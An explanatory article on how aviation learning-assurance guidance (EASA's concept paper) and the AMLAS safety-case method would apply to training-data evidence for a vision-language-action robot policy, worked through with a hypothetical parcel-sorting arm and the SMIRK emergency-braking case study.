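# Learning assurance and training-data requirements for robot policies

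## What are learning assurance and robot policies?

Learning assurance is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) term for the planned actions a developer takes to show, with a level of confidence appropriate to the risk, that it has found and corrected the errors in a machine-learning component's data and training. Under EASA's definition, the component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (work adequately on inputs that were absent from training) and be robust. EASA set out the idea in a series of concept papers and published the second issue in March 2024. A robot policy is the function that maps what a robot senses, together with any instruction, to its next actions. Older robots followed rules that engineers wrote, but many recent policies are large neural networks that learn from recordings of robots at work.

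EASA wrote its guidance for aviation, and it does not bind robot makers. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for building a safety case for one learned component, does not bind them either. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is an open question whether a robot maker that adopted either scheme could produce the evidence it requires.

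### Assurance through requirements and code

Software on an airliner normally follows a standard called DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as one acceptable way, though not the only one, of satisfying the airworthiness rules. How much of the standard applies depends on the software's level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

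Suppose one requirement is that a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes a line of code that checks both conditions, and a tester writes tests for it. The developer records the links between the requirement, the line and the tests, so that a reviewer can also trace any line back to the reason it exists. The developer then checks coverage: every requirement needs a test, and the tests together should exercise the whole structure of the code. At the strictest grade, the tests must also show that each condition changes the outcome by itself. Three tests show this for the warning: low with the gear up (it sounds), high with the gear up (silence), and low with the gear down (silence). Code that no requirement-based test has reached indicates a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for.

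Neither check works for neural networks. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that a network's behaviour lies in its weights, the numbers adjusted by a training algorithm, and that nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Full coverage is too easy to achieve, because a network's code is a sequence of multiplications and additions with almost no branches, and one random input can execute all of it. A score of 100% therefore doesn't show whether the network recognises a runway. Calling the weights a configuration file doesn't help, because DO-178C would then require the developer to verify every behaviour that results from the file.

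Conventional assurance still works at some levels, though. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a developer can meet all the objectives of Level D by treating the trained network as a detailed design from which a programmer writes code. This works because Level D sets no objectives for requirements at that degree of detail. The tracing problem remains, but Level D does not require developers to address it. The problem did arise one level higher, in the case study *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), whose developers found no relevant metric for how well tests cover what the network had learned. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the present limit at Level C, for selected applications, and judge the standard verification methods insufficient above it. The underlying reason, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*,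 is that conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design.

### The burden moves to the data

EASA keeps written requirements for the system as a whole but changes what counts as evidence for the learned part. Its concept paper shifts the assurance effort towards the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the data, and towards the training process and its verification. The agency says a main challenge is gaining confidence that a trained model will perform adequately on operational data it has never seen. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities this September, EASA (2026) explained that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Records of the data and training therefore provide much of the evidence that source code provides in the older scheme. A training set with no examples of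 a wet runway is comparable to a program with a missing branch, except that no line-by-line review will reveal the omission.

A learned component can be checked without relying on a sample if there is a complete list of inputs with a correct answer for each. Christensen and colleagues had such a list for collision avoidance, in the form of a huge table that gives the correct advisory for each encounter. They trained a network to compress the table, ran it on every point of the table's grid, and stored the points it got wrong in a small lookup table. The network alone was right on at least 97% of the data, and with the lookup table it is right on every grid point. Most learned components have no such list. A colour image of only 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no table gives the correct arm movement for every such image. Evidence about a camera-driven robot has to come from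 samples, so the choice of samples matters a great deal.

### Making a robot policy

The training data consists of demonstrations, which are recorded episodes of a robot doing a task. Usually a person drives the arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands many times a second. A sentence such as "put the box in the left bin" labels the episode.

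Imitation learning then fits a network to reproduce the commands. Write o for what the robot sensed at a given moment, ℓ for the instruction, a for the action that the person took, and π for the policy with weights θ. In a common form of the method, training looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible, over every moment of every demonstration:

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ)

The sum grows whenever the network gives a low probability to what the demonstrator did. It has no term for collisions or injuries, so a requirement such as "do not strike a person" enters this kind of training only through what the demonstrators happened to do. This is one reason an assessor would want to know about the demonstrations.

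A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes images and a text instruction and produces actions. Developers usually build one in three stages. They start with a vision-language model, called the backbone, which has already learned from images and text collected largely from the internet. They then pretrain it on pooled demonstrations that many laboratories recorded on many different robot bodies. Finally, they fine-tune it by training it more briefly on demonstrations from the robot that will do the job. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a freely available policy of this kind, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 pooled demonstrations. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), between 10 and 150 further demonstrations are enough to adapt it to a particular robot.

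In operation, the policy runs in a loop, and each pass is one control step. A visual encoder cuts the current camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the instruction. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) distinguishes policies that then produce actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model produces words, from policies with a separate action head that generates continuous values, often by refining random noise over several iterations. Either way, the result is typically a small change in the gripper's position and angle and a command to open or close it. The robot carries this out, and the cameras supply new images for the next pass.

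### A parcel-sorting arm

The running example is a hypothetical installation in a parcel depot, where a fixed arm beside a conveyor picks up parcels and sorts them into bins while people work within its reach. One camera is above the belt and another is on the arm's wrist. The firm installing the arm downloaded an open VLA policy, pretrained on about a million pooled demonstrations, and fine-tuned it on 2,000 demonstrations that its own staff recorded at the depot.

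The 2,000 demonstrations are a generous number by the survey's standard, but they make up about 0.2% of the robot demonstrations used to train the policy. The firm can say who recorded those 2,000, on which days, with which parcels and in what lighting. For everything else, it depends on other people's records, which may not exist.

### Three data sets and a domain

Before fine-tuning, the firm divides its episodes into three sets of, say, 1,600, 200 and 200. Only the first set, the training set, is used to adjust the weights. The engineers use the second, the validation set, to compare versions of the policy and decide when to stop training. They hold back the third, the test set, and use it once, at the end. If they train twenty versions and keep the one with the best validation score, part of that score is luck, and only data that played no role in the choice can give a fair estimate of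 the policy's performance. EASA bases learning assurance on three separate, independent sets of this kind.

If the arm handles 200 fresh test parcels without a failure, the firm can claim with 95% confidence that the arm's failure rate is below about 1.5%, because a policy that failed that often would get through 200 trials without a failure only about one time in twenty. At 10,000 parcels a day, a 1.5% failure rate would still mean 150 failures. The claim holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the arm will work, and 200 picks of the same ten boxes on one afternoon meet neither requirement.

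The operational design domain (ODD) states those conditions as a set of parameters with ranges within which the learned component must work. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system. The ODD refines that domain with details that matter to a model, such as image brightness, contrast, or blur from a vibrating camera. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that the car industry uses "ODD" for the system-level description instead. For the parcel arm, the ODD might list the light on the belt, the size, weight and surface of the parcels, the belt speed, and whether a person's hands are in view.

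Once written, the ODD guides data collection and gives the operator conditions to monitor in service. It is also the standard for judging whether the data is complete and representative. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) treats these two properties as the parts of ODD coverage. Data is complete if it covers the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative if it follows the distribution that the domain prescribes. Suppose one parcel in fifty is a soft plastic bag. A set of 2,000 demonstrations with no bags is incomplete. If half the demonstrations show bags, the set covers that condition but is unrepresentative, because it overstates how common bags are. The amount of data needed for completeness grows quickly with the number of parameters. Six parameters divided into five bands each make 15,625 combinations,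 so if each of the firm's 2,000 local demonstrations falls into one combination, together they cover at most 13% of them.

### Why look to aviation, and where the comparison strains

Aviation is an attractive model because its regulator has written down requirements for data. EASA's concept paper covers, among other things, where data came from, what requirements its annotation must meet, and how independent the test set is, and a robot maker can work through these one at a time. However, Issue 02 of the paper covers models that stay fixed after approval, and it excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and systems that act on their own authority. An arm that picks parcels without human oversight of its choices would, by analogy, belong to the last group. EASA addresses both excluded subjects in a proposed Issue 03, which it published for comment in June 2026.

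A deeper difference is that a robot policy's actions change what it sees next. After a sign classifier misreads a runway sign, the next picture is much the same as it would have been, but when the parcel arm nudges a box, the next image shows the box in a new place, perhaps one that no demonstrator ever produced. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while the scene resembles its training data and, in the worst case, errs at every step after its first slip. A first slip at step t of T then leads to T − t + 1 errors, and the expected number of errors can reach ε × T(T + 1)/2. If ε is 0.001 and T is 300, that is about 45 errors, compared with 0.3 if the feedback is ignored. Real policies recover from many slips, especially if the demonstrations include recoveries, so 45 is an upper limit. But a test set of recordings can only measure how well the policy's actions match a person's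 in scenes that the person created, so the firm has to run the arm to find out how often it fails. Aviation has feedback loops too, since a pilot who follows a collision advisory changes the encounter, but a handful of numbers describes the situation there.

The tasks are also open-ended, because a VLA policy accepts any sentence as an instruction, whereas a sign classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers. The firm can restrict its arm to a dozen approved instructions and write an ODD around them, but the weights will still contain whatever the policy learned from a million demonstrations of other tasks, such as opening drawers and wiping tables. Conventional software developers use coverage checks partly to find functions that nobody asked for, but these checks can't reveal them in a neural network, where coverage reaches 100% after one image.

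## What data evidence does the European aviation regulator ask for?

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper sets out learning assurance as a list of numbered objectives, each describing something the applicant (the firm seeking approval) should do. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a suggested way of meeting the objective. Most of the evidence about data comes from meeting ten of these objectives. DA-03 and DA-04 cover requirements, and DM-01 to DM-08 cover data management. The applicant first submits a plan for meeting them.

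### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the design of its parts, and the right arm runs up from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. EASA extends the V into a W. The first stroke runs down from the requirements through data management to training, and the second runs up through tests of the trained model. In the third, the developer converts that model into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, called the inference model. The fourth runs up through tests of the inference model, first alone and then inside the whole system. Ordinary parts such as displays follow a V in parallel. The developer may have to return to an earlier step, for example to collect more data after a poor test result.

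The concept paper applies the process to a visual landing system made by the company Daedalean. A camera on the nose of a light aircraft films the ground in daylight and good visibility. A neural network finds the runway and its four corners, and conventional software works out how far the aircraft is from its glide path. The pilot sees the result on a display and flies the aircraft. EASA bases the example on two earlier reports, one it wrote with Daedalean in 2020 and one the FAA published in 2022. EASA warns that its examples are partial and are not meant to meet every objective.

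### Requirements for the domain and the data

Under DA-03, the applicant lists the ODD parameters and their ranges, and links them to the operational domain of the whole system. For the landing system, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, plus brightness and contrast for the camera. The ODD may be narrower than the operational domain. For example, if the network performs badly in haze, the applicant can exclude haze from the ODD even though the aircraft may fly in it. The system then has to detect haze and withhold its guidance.

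The applicant also considers which unusual data to expect. An edge case is rare in one parameter, such as a very low sun, and a corner case is rare in several at once. Some corner cases are impossible and need no data. The applicant should also look for inliers, which are wrong values that look normal. Experts in the system and in the learned component then review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. The landing system's eight parameters describe only a little of what can vary in its input, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. EASA accepts that nobody can specify every background that might appear in an image.

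Under DA-04, the applicant writes the data quality requirements (DQRs) and later checks its data against them. EASA lists eight subjects for the DQRs to cover. The two reports on the landing system do not state DQRs explicitly, although EASA says DQRs would be central to a real assessment, so the right-hand column below gives invented ones for the parcel arm.

| Subject in DA-04 | A possible requirement for the parcel arm |
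|---|---|
| Relevance to the intended use | Every episode shows an arm moving a parcel from a belt to a bin |
| Ability to determine the origin | Each episode's record names the site, robot, operator and date |
| Annotation process | Two people agree on the instruction that labels each episode |
| Format, accuracy and resolution | Joint angles are accurate to 0.1°, and images have at least 224 by 224 pixels |
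| Traceability from origin to final use | The firm can regenerate every training example from the original recording |
| Protection against corruption | Checksums match after every transfer and before every training run |
| Completeness and representativeness | Soft bags appear in about 2% of episodes, and in every lighting band |
| Independence of the three data sets | No parcel in the test set appears in the other two sets |

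The suggested means of compliance adds timeliness, meaning confidence that the data still applies during the period of use. If the depot's largest customer changes its packaging, the firm's older recordings become less timely. When data comes from outside the firm, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage of the pipeline as the origin if the applicant explains what happened to the data before that stage.

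### Collection, labelling and preparation

DM-01 calls for an inventory of sources and for data that matches the operational design domain (ODD) and meets the data quality requirements (DQRs). If the applicant uses only part of a source, it has to show that its sampling keeps the data complete and representative. It may fill gaps with altered copies of existing examples, such as rotated images, or with synthetic data.

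For DM-02, the applicant provides the labelled data, the annotators' instructions and evidence that the labels meet the DQRs. Annotators for the landing system marked the four corners of the runway in every image. EASA reports that several people worked independently on the labels and their validation. Reviewers then checked labels by hand, compared them with other data sources and applied ISO 2859-1, a standard for judging a batch from a sample. An applicant that pays another company to label its data must still set the quality the supplier has to achieve.

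This kind of check works because a runway corner has a true position, so a second annotator can catch the first one's mistake. In imitation learning, the label is the demonstrator's command. Two skilled people may move the same parcel by different safe routes, so a difference between their commands doesn't necessarily mean that either made an error. The parcel firm could check that each episode ended with the parcel in the right bin and involved no collision. That would be useful evidence, but a check on the whole episode could miss a bad command that the demonstrator corrected a second later.

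DM-03, DM-04 and DM-05 cover data preparation. The applicant defines the preparation operations and documents how it cleaned the data and transformed any of the cleaned data into features, which are quantities that make learning easier. For the landing system, EASA describes converting raw images to 8-bit colour, removing irrelevant information and possibly changing colour, brightness and contrast. The developers can reproduce each step exactly and keep a record of it. DM-05 did not apply because their network learns its own features from the pixels.

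An assessor has good reason to want these records, because preparation can introduce errors into sound data. One common way to fill in a missing value is to insert the average. If the parcel firm did this for a missing joint angle, the result might be a pose that the arm never held. Scaling can go wrong too. Min–max normalisation converts each value x into

x′ = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

so that all values lie between 0 and 1. If the arm normally moves between 0 and 5 cm in a step and one faulty record reads 50 cm, every normal movement ends up in the bottom tenth of the scale. EASA notes that developers may postpone normalisation until they have dealt with outliers, and it expects a mechanism that keeps the data in line with the DQRs after every transformation.

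### Allocation and verification

Under DM-06, the applicant delivers the training, validation and test sets and shows that they are as independent as the DQRs require. For the landing system, the developers took account of runways and landings when dividing the images, so that the test set would include runways the network had not trained on. A separate group created the test set, and the developers had no access to it.

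Under DM-07, the applicant verifies the data against the data quality requirements (DQRs) at each step of the data process and keeps the results as evidence. EASA suggests methods for five properties: completeness, representativeness, accuracy, traceability and independence. For example, an applicant can check completeness by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into cells and counting the examples in each.

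For a simple parameter, a standard statistical test can check representativeness. Suppose the landing system's ODD gives equal weight to four periods of the day, and a set of 400 images contains 160, 100, 80 and 60 from these periods. A chi-square test squares each difference from the expected 100, divides by 100 and adds the results:

(60² + 0² + 20² + 40²) / 100 = 56

A representative sample would give a figure above 7.8 only about one time in twenty, so this set clearly fails the test. However, the test assumes independent images, and consecutive frames from a few landings are far from independent. Robot demonstrations have the same problem because each contains hundreds of nearly identical frames.

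EASA also cautions that tests of this sort may be too shallow for images. One alternative is a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that data comes from the intended distribution. The applicant has to show that the estimate is high for data from inside the distribution and low for data from outside it, and neither check needs labels. The landing system's developers used a discriminator and also reviewed their parameters. EASA wants the applicant to set the criteria for choosing a method beforehand, because otherwise the applicant could look for a method that its data happens to pass.

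The accuracy check covers errors from sensors, sampling, cleaning and annotation. Bias can enter, for instance, when developers collect images with one camera and the finished system uses another. The landing system's developers avoid this by collecting data from the same source the system uses in operation. The parcel firm can do the same for its 2,000 local demonstrations, but other laboratories chose the cameras for the rest.

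In DM-08, the final step, the applicant confirms that it identified the input space correctly, reassesses the ODD, and verifies that all three data sets meet their requirements and that the test set covers the whole ODD. This step can begin early but can finish only after the inference model has passed its tests on the target hardware, because the model's behaviour can show that the original ODD was wrong. If the landing system failed mainly on wet runways that reflect the sky, for example, its developers would have to add surface water to the ODD and collect more data. As evidence that nobody used the landing system's test set during development, EASA notes that nobody labelled it until the test phase.

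Meeting these objectives produces a connected set of records for the assessor, and the applicant has to keep the data sets and processing tools under version control. EASA also treats assessing the data's completeness and representativeness as a prerequisite for any bound on how much worse the model might perform on new data.

### Assurance levels

The amount of evidence EASA asks for depends on how serious a failure would be and how much authority the learned system has. EASA uses the usual levels for airborne items, with A the strictest. Depending on the level, the applicant must meet an objective with independence (someone other than the developer does the checking), must meet it without independence, or may decide whether to meet it. The DQRs can also vary by level. At the stricter levels, the test set should be strictly independent of the other data, while a low-criticality application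 might tolerate a stated proportion of shared data.

For supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a correct answer, EASA will initially accept airborne items at Levels C and D but not at the higher Levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, it will accept only Level D. It cites limited operational experience and a lack of ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. Conventional developers can sometimes give a part a lower level because another part guards against its failure, but EASA doesn't allow this for items within a learned constituent.

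The landing system may fall outside these limits. In the example, EASA assumes that the system could contribute to failures classified as high as "hazardous", which normally requires Level B on a large airliner. Rules for light aircraft can be more lenient, so Level C might be possible, but the example is meant to illustrate the process and is not a precedent for approval.

If an applicant can only partly meet some objectives, EASA expects it to add a layer of protection to reduce the remaining risk. The example includes no such layer because EASA considers the landing system able to meet all the relevant objectives in full. This judgement is generous, given that nobody had explicitly written down the system's data requirements.

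Issue 02 covers only part of the technology in EASA's AI roadmap. The agency groups generative AI based on large language models with hybrid techniques, which it leaves to later issues. A VLA policy with a language model at its core therefore fits the guidance less well than a small network trained only on demonstrations, even though a robot policy might seem to qualify for Level C by analogy because imitation learning is supervised learning.

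### What MLEAP found about completeness and representativeness

Issue 02 sets no numerical threshold for a complete or representative data set. To find workable methods, EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project, which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out from 2022 to 2024. The final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), draws on more than 80 references and identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. These include how engineers define the ODD and other aspects of data quality.

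The researchers first tried candidate methods on small practice data sets, then on larger data sets for similar tasks. They applied the most promising methods to three aviation tasks. The first was transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target word error rate of 10% despite noise and different accents. The second was detecting lightning damage and dents in pictures of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third was collision avoidance for drones, where a network had to reproduce the contents of lookup tables.

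EASA describes several of the methods in Issue 02. Principal component analysis compresses the data into two or three dimensions so an expert can look for clusters and empty areas in a plot. An entropy measure can pick out regions so complex that they probably need more examples. Similarity analysis compares two data sets, such as the training and test sets, to see whether they have the same characteristics.

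These methods gave results for tables and images, but the experiments on numerical representations of speech produced nothing helpful. The MLEAP Consortium found that no tested method could separate even some of the influencing factors, partly because most of the tools had been built for other purposes. It rejected few of the methods outright and found the results encouraging, but concluded that no method was sufficient alone and that all needed rigorous expert analysis. EASA similarly says that applicants must assess completeness case by case with several methods, and that most cases need extensive expert work and judgement.

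Because DM-07 relies on judgement, it is hard to use as a pass/fail test. Two competent experts could look at the same plot and disagree about whether a gap matters. In aviation, the applicant has to persuade a regulator, who can ask for more evidence. A robot maker that follows the scheme voluntarily would have to find an outside reviewer or judge its own data. It would also have less experience to draw on, because none of MLEAP's three tasks combined images, instructions and joint readings, as a robot demonstration does.

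### Guidance, proposals and law

Issue 02 is guidance, and EASA says it is not yet definitive or detailed. It can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document used to settle how a product should show compliance. EASA also acknowledges that some objectives assume capabilities that current technology may not have.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Article 10 sets the data requirements for high-risk AI systems. Training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. Developers must also manage issues such as the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, possible biases, and gaps. DA-04 contains many of the same requirements in terms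 closer to engineering practice. The Act applies to aviation through the sector's own rules. EASA explains that Article 108 amends the basic EU regulation on aviation safety, and that authorities must apply the Act coherently with aviation's certification processes.

EASA took a first step towards such rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the NPA as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Article 10. The notice is a non-binding draft for comment that proposes detailed but generic specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to bring the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. The list of recent work that EASA gave to a conference in September 2026 includes the first notice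 but not the second.

The next issue of the concept paper, Issue 03, is also a proposal. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026 and still called it a proposed issue in its September paper. Even a final version would be guidance, although EASA intends it to support future rules.

A joint committee of SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe is preparing an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee was still working on the standard when EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024. EASA expects to refine the means of compliance for DA-04 as that work progresses, so the wording a robot maker would borrow today for its data requirements is provisional even within aviation.

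## How does AMLAS turn data evidence into a safety argument?

EASA lists what an applicant should do with its data. In AMLAS, the University of York's method, developers do similar work and also write an argument for why the results are good enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method for any industry that uses autonomous systems. The guidance had reached version 1.1 by 2022 (University of York, *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide*, 2022), and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly revised process.

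York's researchers designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, which suits imitation learning. However, Paterson and colleagues say they focus mostly on traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models. A VLA policy is therefore at the edge of AMLAS's scope, as it is at the edge of EASA's.

### Claims, strategies and evidence

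A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the training data is sufficient". When no single document can establish a claim, engineers use a strategy to break it into smaller claims, until evidence such as a test report can support each one directly. They usually draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. They attach the context in which each claim holds, the assumptions behind it and the justification for each strategy.

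Suppose the parcel firm claims that its staff labelled every episode correctly. It could divide this into a claim that the instruction names the right bin, supported by barcode records, and a claim that the parcel went into that bin, supported by photographs. Both pieces of evidence might be sound. But if a clock error made the computer pair each command with an image from half a second earlier, the original claim would still be false, because the strategy covers only two of the ways a label can be wrong.

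AMLAS provides argument patterns, which are trees with blanks for the developer to fill in. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, although Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

### The six stages

In Stage 1, engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. They start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then consider how many signs the car will pass and how many video frames will show each one. From this they derive a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

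Stage 2 turns this into a measurable requirement. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. This score reflects missed signs and false or badly placed detections. Stage 3 covers the data, and in Stage 4 the developers train candidate models and choose one. In Stage 5, people who did not develop the model verify it on data that its developers have never seen. Stage 6 covers installing the model in the system and testing it there.

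Each stage ends with a completed argument pattern, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they get a bad result at any point. The safety requirements for the whole system come from outside AMLAS, and the argument includes an explicit assumption that the hazard analysis produced the correct requirements.

### Requirements for the data

In Stage 3, the developer writes data requirements covering four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

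Relevance concerns how well the data matches the equipment and surroundings in which the model will work. Under one requirement in the guidance, every image must come from a camera position like the one on the vehicle, which excludes aerial views. Completeness concerns whether the data covers the ways conditions can vary. Hawkins and colleagues give a road-sign example in which just four factors make 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems will have gaps, but the developer has to identify the gaps and explain why they don't undermine the safety case.

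Accuracy includes the quality of the labels, which can depend heavily on the labelling procedure. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which three specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by discussing them until they agreed. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the labels reached by discussion.

Balance concerns how many examples there are of each class or feature. The guidance's warning example is a model for predicting kidney injury, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. Balance differs from representativeness in EASA's sense. A representative set for the parcel arm has soft bags in 2% of its episodes, while a balanced one might need far more so that the policy learns to handle them. A firm following both schemes would have to say which distribution it wanted in each data set, and why.

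The developer then writes a justification report explaining why data that meets these requirements would make it possible to train a model that meets the safety requirements. The justification usually involves expert review and statistical analysis. This report is probably the hardest document in Stage 3 to write well, and Paterson and colleagues list the safety justification for the four properties among their open questions.

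### Data sets and records

AMLAS divides the data into development data, internal test data and verification data. Development data includes the training and validation sets, so it would cover the parcel firm's 1,600 training episodes and 200 validation episodes. The developers use internal test data to judge candidate models, and they release a model for verification only when they think it is ready. The firm could use its last 200 episodes for internal testing or for verification, but not both, so the firm would need to record another set.

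The people who collect verification data should try to make the model fail in realistic ways, and they must keep the details of the data from the developers. For the parcel arm, they might choose a torn bag under a flickering lamp. The 2021 guidance requires all three sets to meet the data requirements, but Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because it will over-represent difficult cases. This makes it useful for exposing weaknesses, but the firm would need a separate, representative set of trials to estimate how often the arm will fail on an ordinary day.

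The developer keeps a data generation log of the decisions made during data collection, preparation and augmentation (adding altered or synthetic examples). If the developer reuses existing data, they should explain in the log why it applies to the new setting and state any assumptions about its relevance. The developer then checks the datasets against the requirements, records the validation results and justifies any discrepancies.

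The argument pattern connects these records to a top claim that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. It splits this claim into two. The first is that the data requirements are good enough, with the justification report as evidence. The second is that the data meets those requirements. The pattern splits this second claim by property and uses validation results as evidence for each. The log provides the context.

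### A data argument for the parcel arm

Suppose a hazard analysis finds that a falling parcel could injure someone, and the firm decides that at most one pick in 10,000 may drop a parcel outside a bin. Its top claim is that its data is sufficient for a policy that must meet this limit. Its strategy is to argue first that the data requirements are adequate and then that the data meets them for each property, treating the 2,000 local demonstrations and the roughly one million pooled demonstrations separately.

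| Claim | Evidence available | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data meeting the requirements makes the drop limit achievable | A review by depot staff and a safety engineer | **Lacks evidence** beyond expert opinion |
| The local demonstrations are relevant | Records showing the same arm, cameras and belt | Supported |
| The pooled demonstrations are relevant to this arm | None, unless their creators kept suitable records | **Lacks evidence** |
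| The local demonstrations cover every combination of conditions in the ODD | Counts showing at most 13% of 15,625 combinations | False as worded |
| The commands in the local demonstrations are accurate | Every parcel reached the right bin without a drop | Partly supported |
| The commands in the pooled demonstrations are accurate | None from the firm's own checks | **Lacks evidence** |
| The local demonstrations include enough soft bags and heavy parcels | Counts of each type | **Lacks evidence** that the counts are enough |

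The firm could fix the false claim by narrowing the ODD, collecting more demonstrations or justifying the gaps in coverage. The pooled data is a bigger problem. The firm could call the downloaded policy a starting model and leave its training data out of the data argument. Paterson and colleagues do something similar in their road-sign example, which starts from a network trained for an autonomous truck. Their developer writes in the model development log that the driving scenes are believed to be similar enough. The parcel firm could write a comparable sentence, but the policy's behaviour would still depend on the pooled demonstrations, and the firm would need evidence to support that belief.

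### SMIRK, a worked example

The fullest public example of AMLAS is a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the case, along with the software and data, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then flags objects unlike those in the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone, for example. The ODD is deliberately limited to a simple country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

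The 20 data requirements specify, for example, pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, and boxes around pedestrians that are no more than 10% too large. The developers adapted many of the requirements from earlier research, replacing the word "sufficient" with something more specific. They also had to choose a mix of pedestrians, and settled on 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. This roughly follows the proportions in deadly accidents in Sweden, but with more women, for fairness.

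The team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes, amounting to about 185 GB of data. The internal test set has 139,526 images and the verification set has 208,884. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model carried out the verification, with these results:

| Measure | Limit used in the check | Pedestrian network alone | With the second network |
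|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The second network brought false detections below the limit, but it also rejected real people. Misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. Over all distances, a male road worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The training data contained no road workers and no children, because the developers kept each simulated person in only one of the three data sets. This made the test more independent, but it also meant that only the collection as a whole, not the training set, met the requirement to include every type of pedestrian.

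In the simulator, the complete SMIRK system braked as soon as it could in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23, including all four with a road worker. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

Borg and colleagues found negative examples (images without a pedestrian) difficult because nothing appears in a simulator unless someone puts it there. They also took a long time to agree on how to count errors, since a correctly spotted pedestrian counts as a false detection if the box around them is badly drawn. Industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, and no partner volunteered to host the data long term. The team expects data management to be one of the two stages that would change most for a real vehicle.

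### Well formed and still wrong

A pattern helps mainly with the structure of an assurance case, so a developer can fill in every part of it and still reach a false conclusion. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on ethics assurance for AI, adopts a definition of confidence in an assurance case that includes both its structure and its correctness.

For example, one SMIRK requirement is that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the verification check allowed 3%. The complete component failed on 2.3%, which passes the check but not the requirement as written. Either the requirement or the check has the wrong figure, yet the verification team, which had also formally inspected the requirements document, concluded that the component met every requirement.

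Defenders of safety cases can reply that the method makes such mistakes easier to find. Borg and colleagues published the requirement, the check and the counts, so a reader can compare them. An unsupported assumption in a diagram is also easier to challenge than one that nobody wrote down. Some researchers also search for "defeaters", reasons an argument might fail. According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), researchers have started using language models to generate defeaters.

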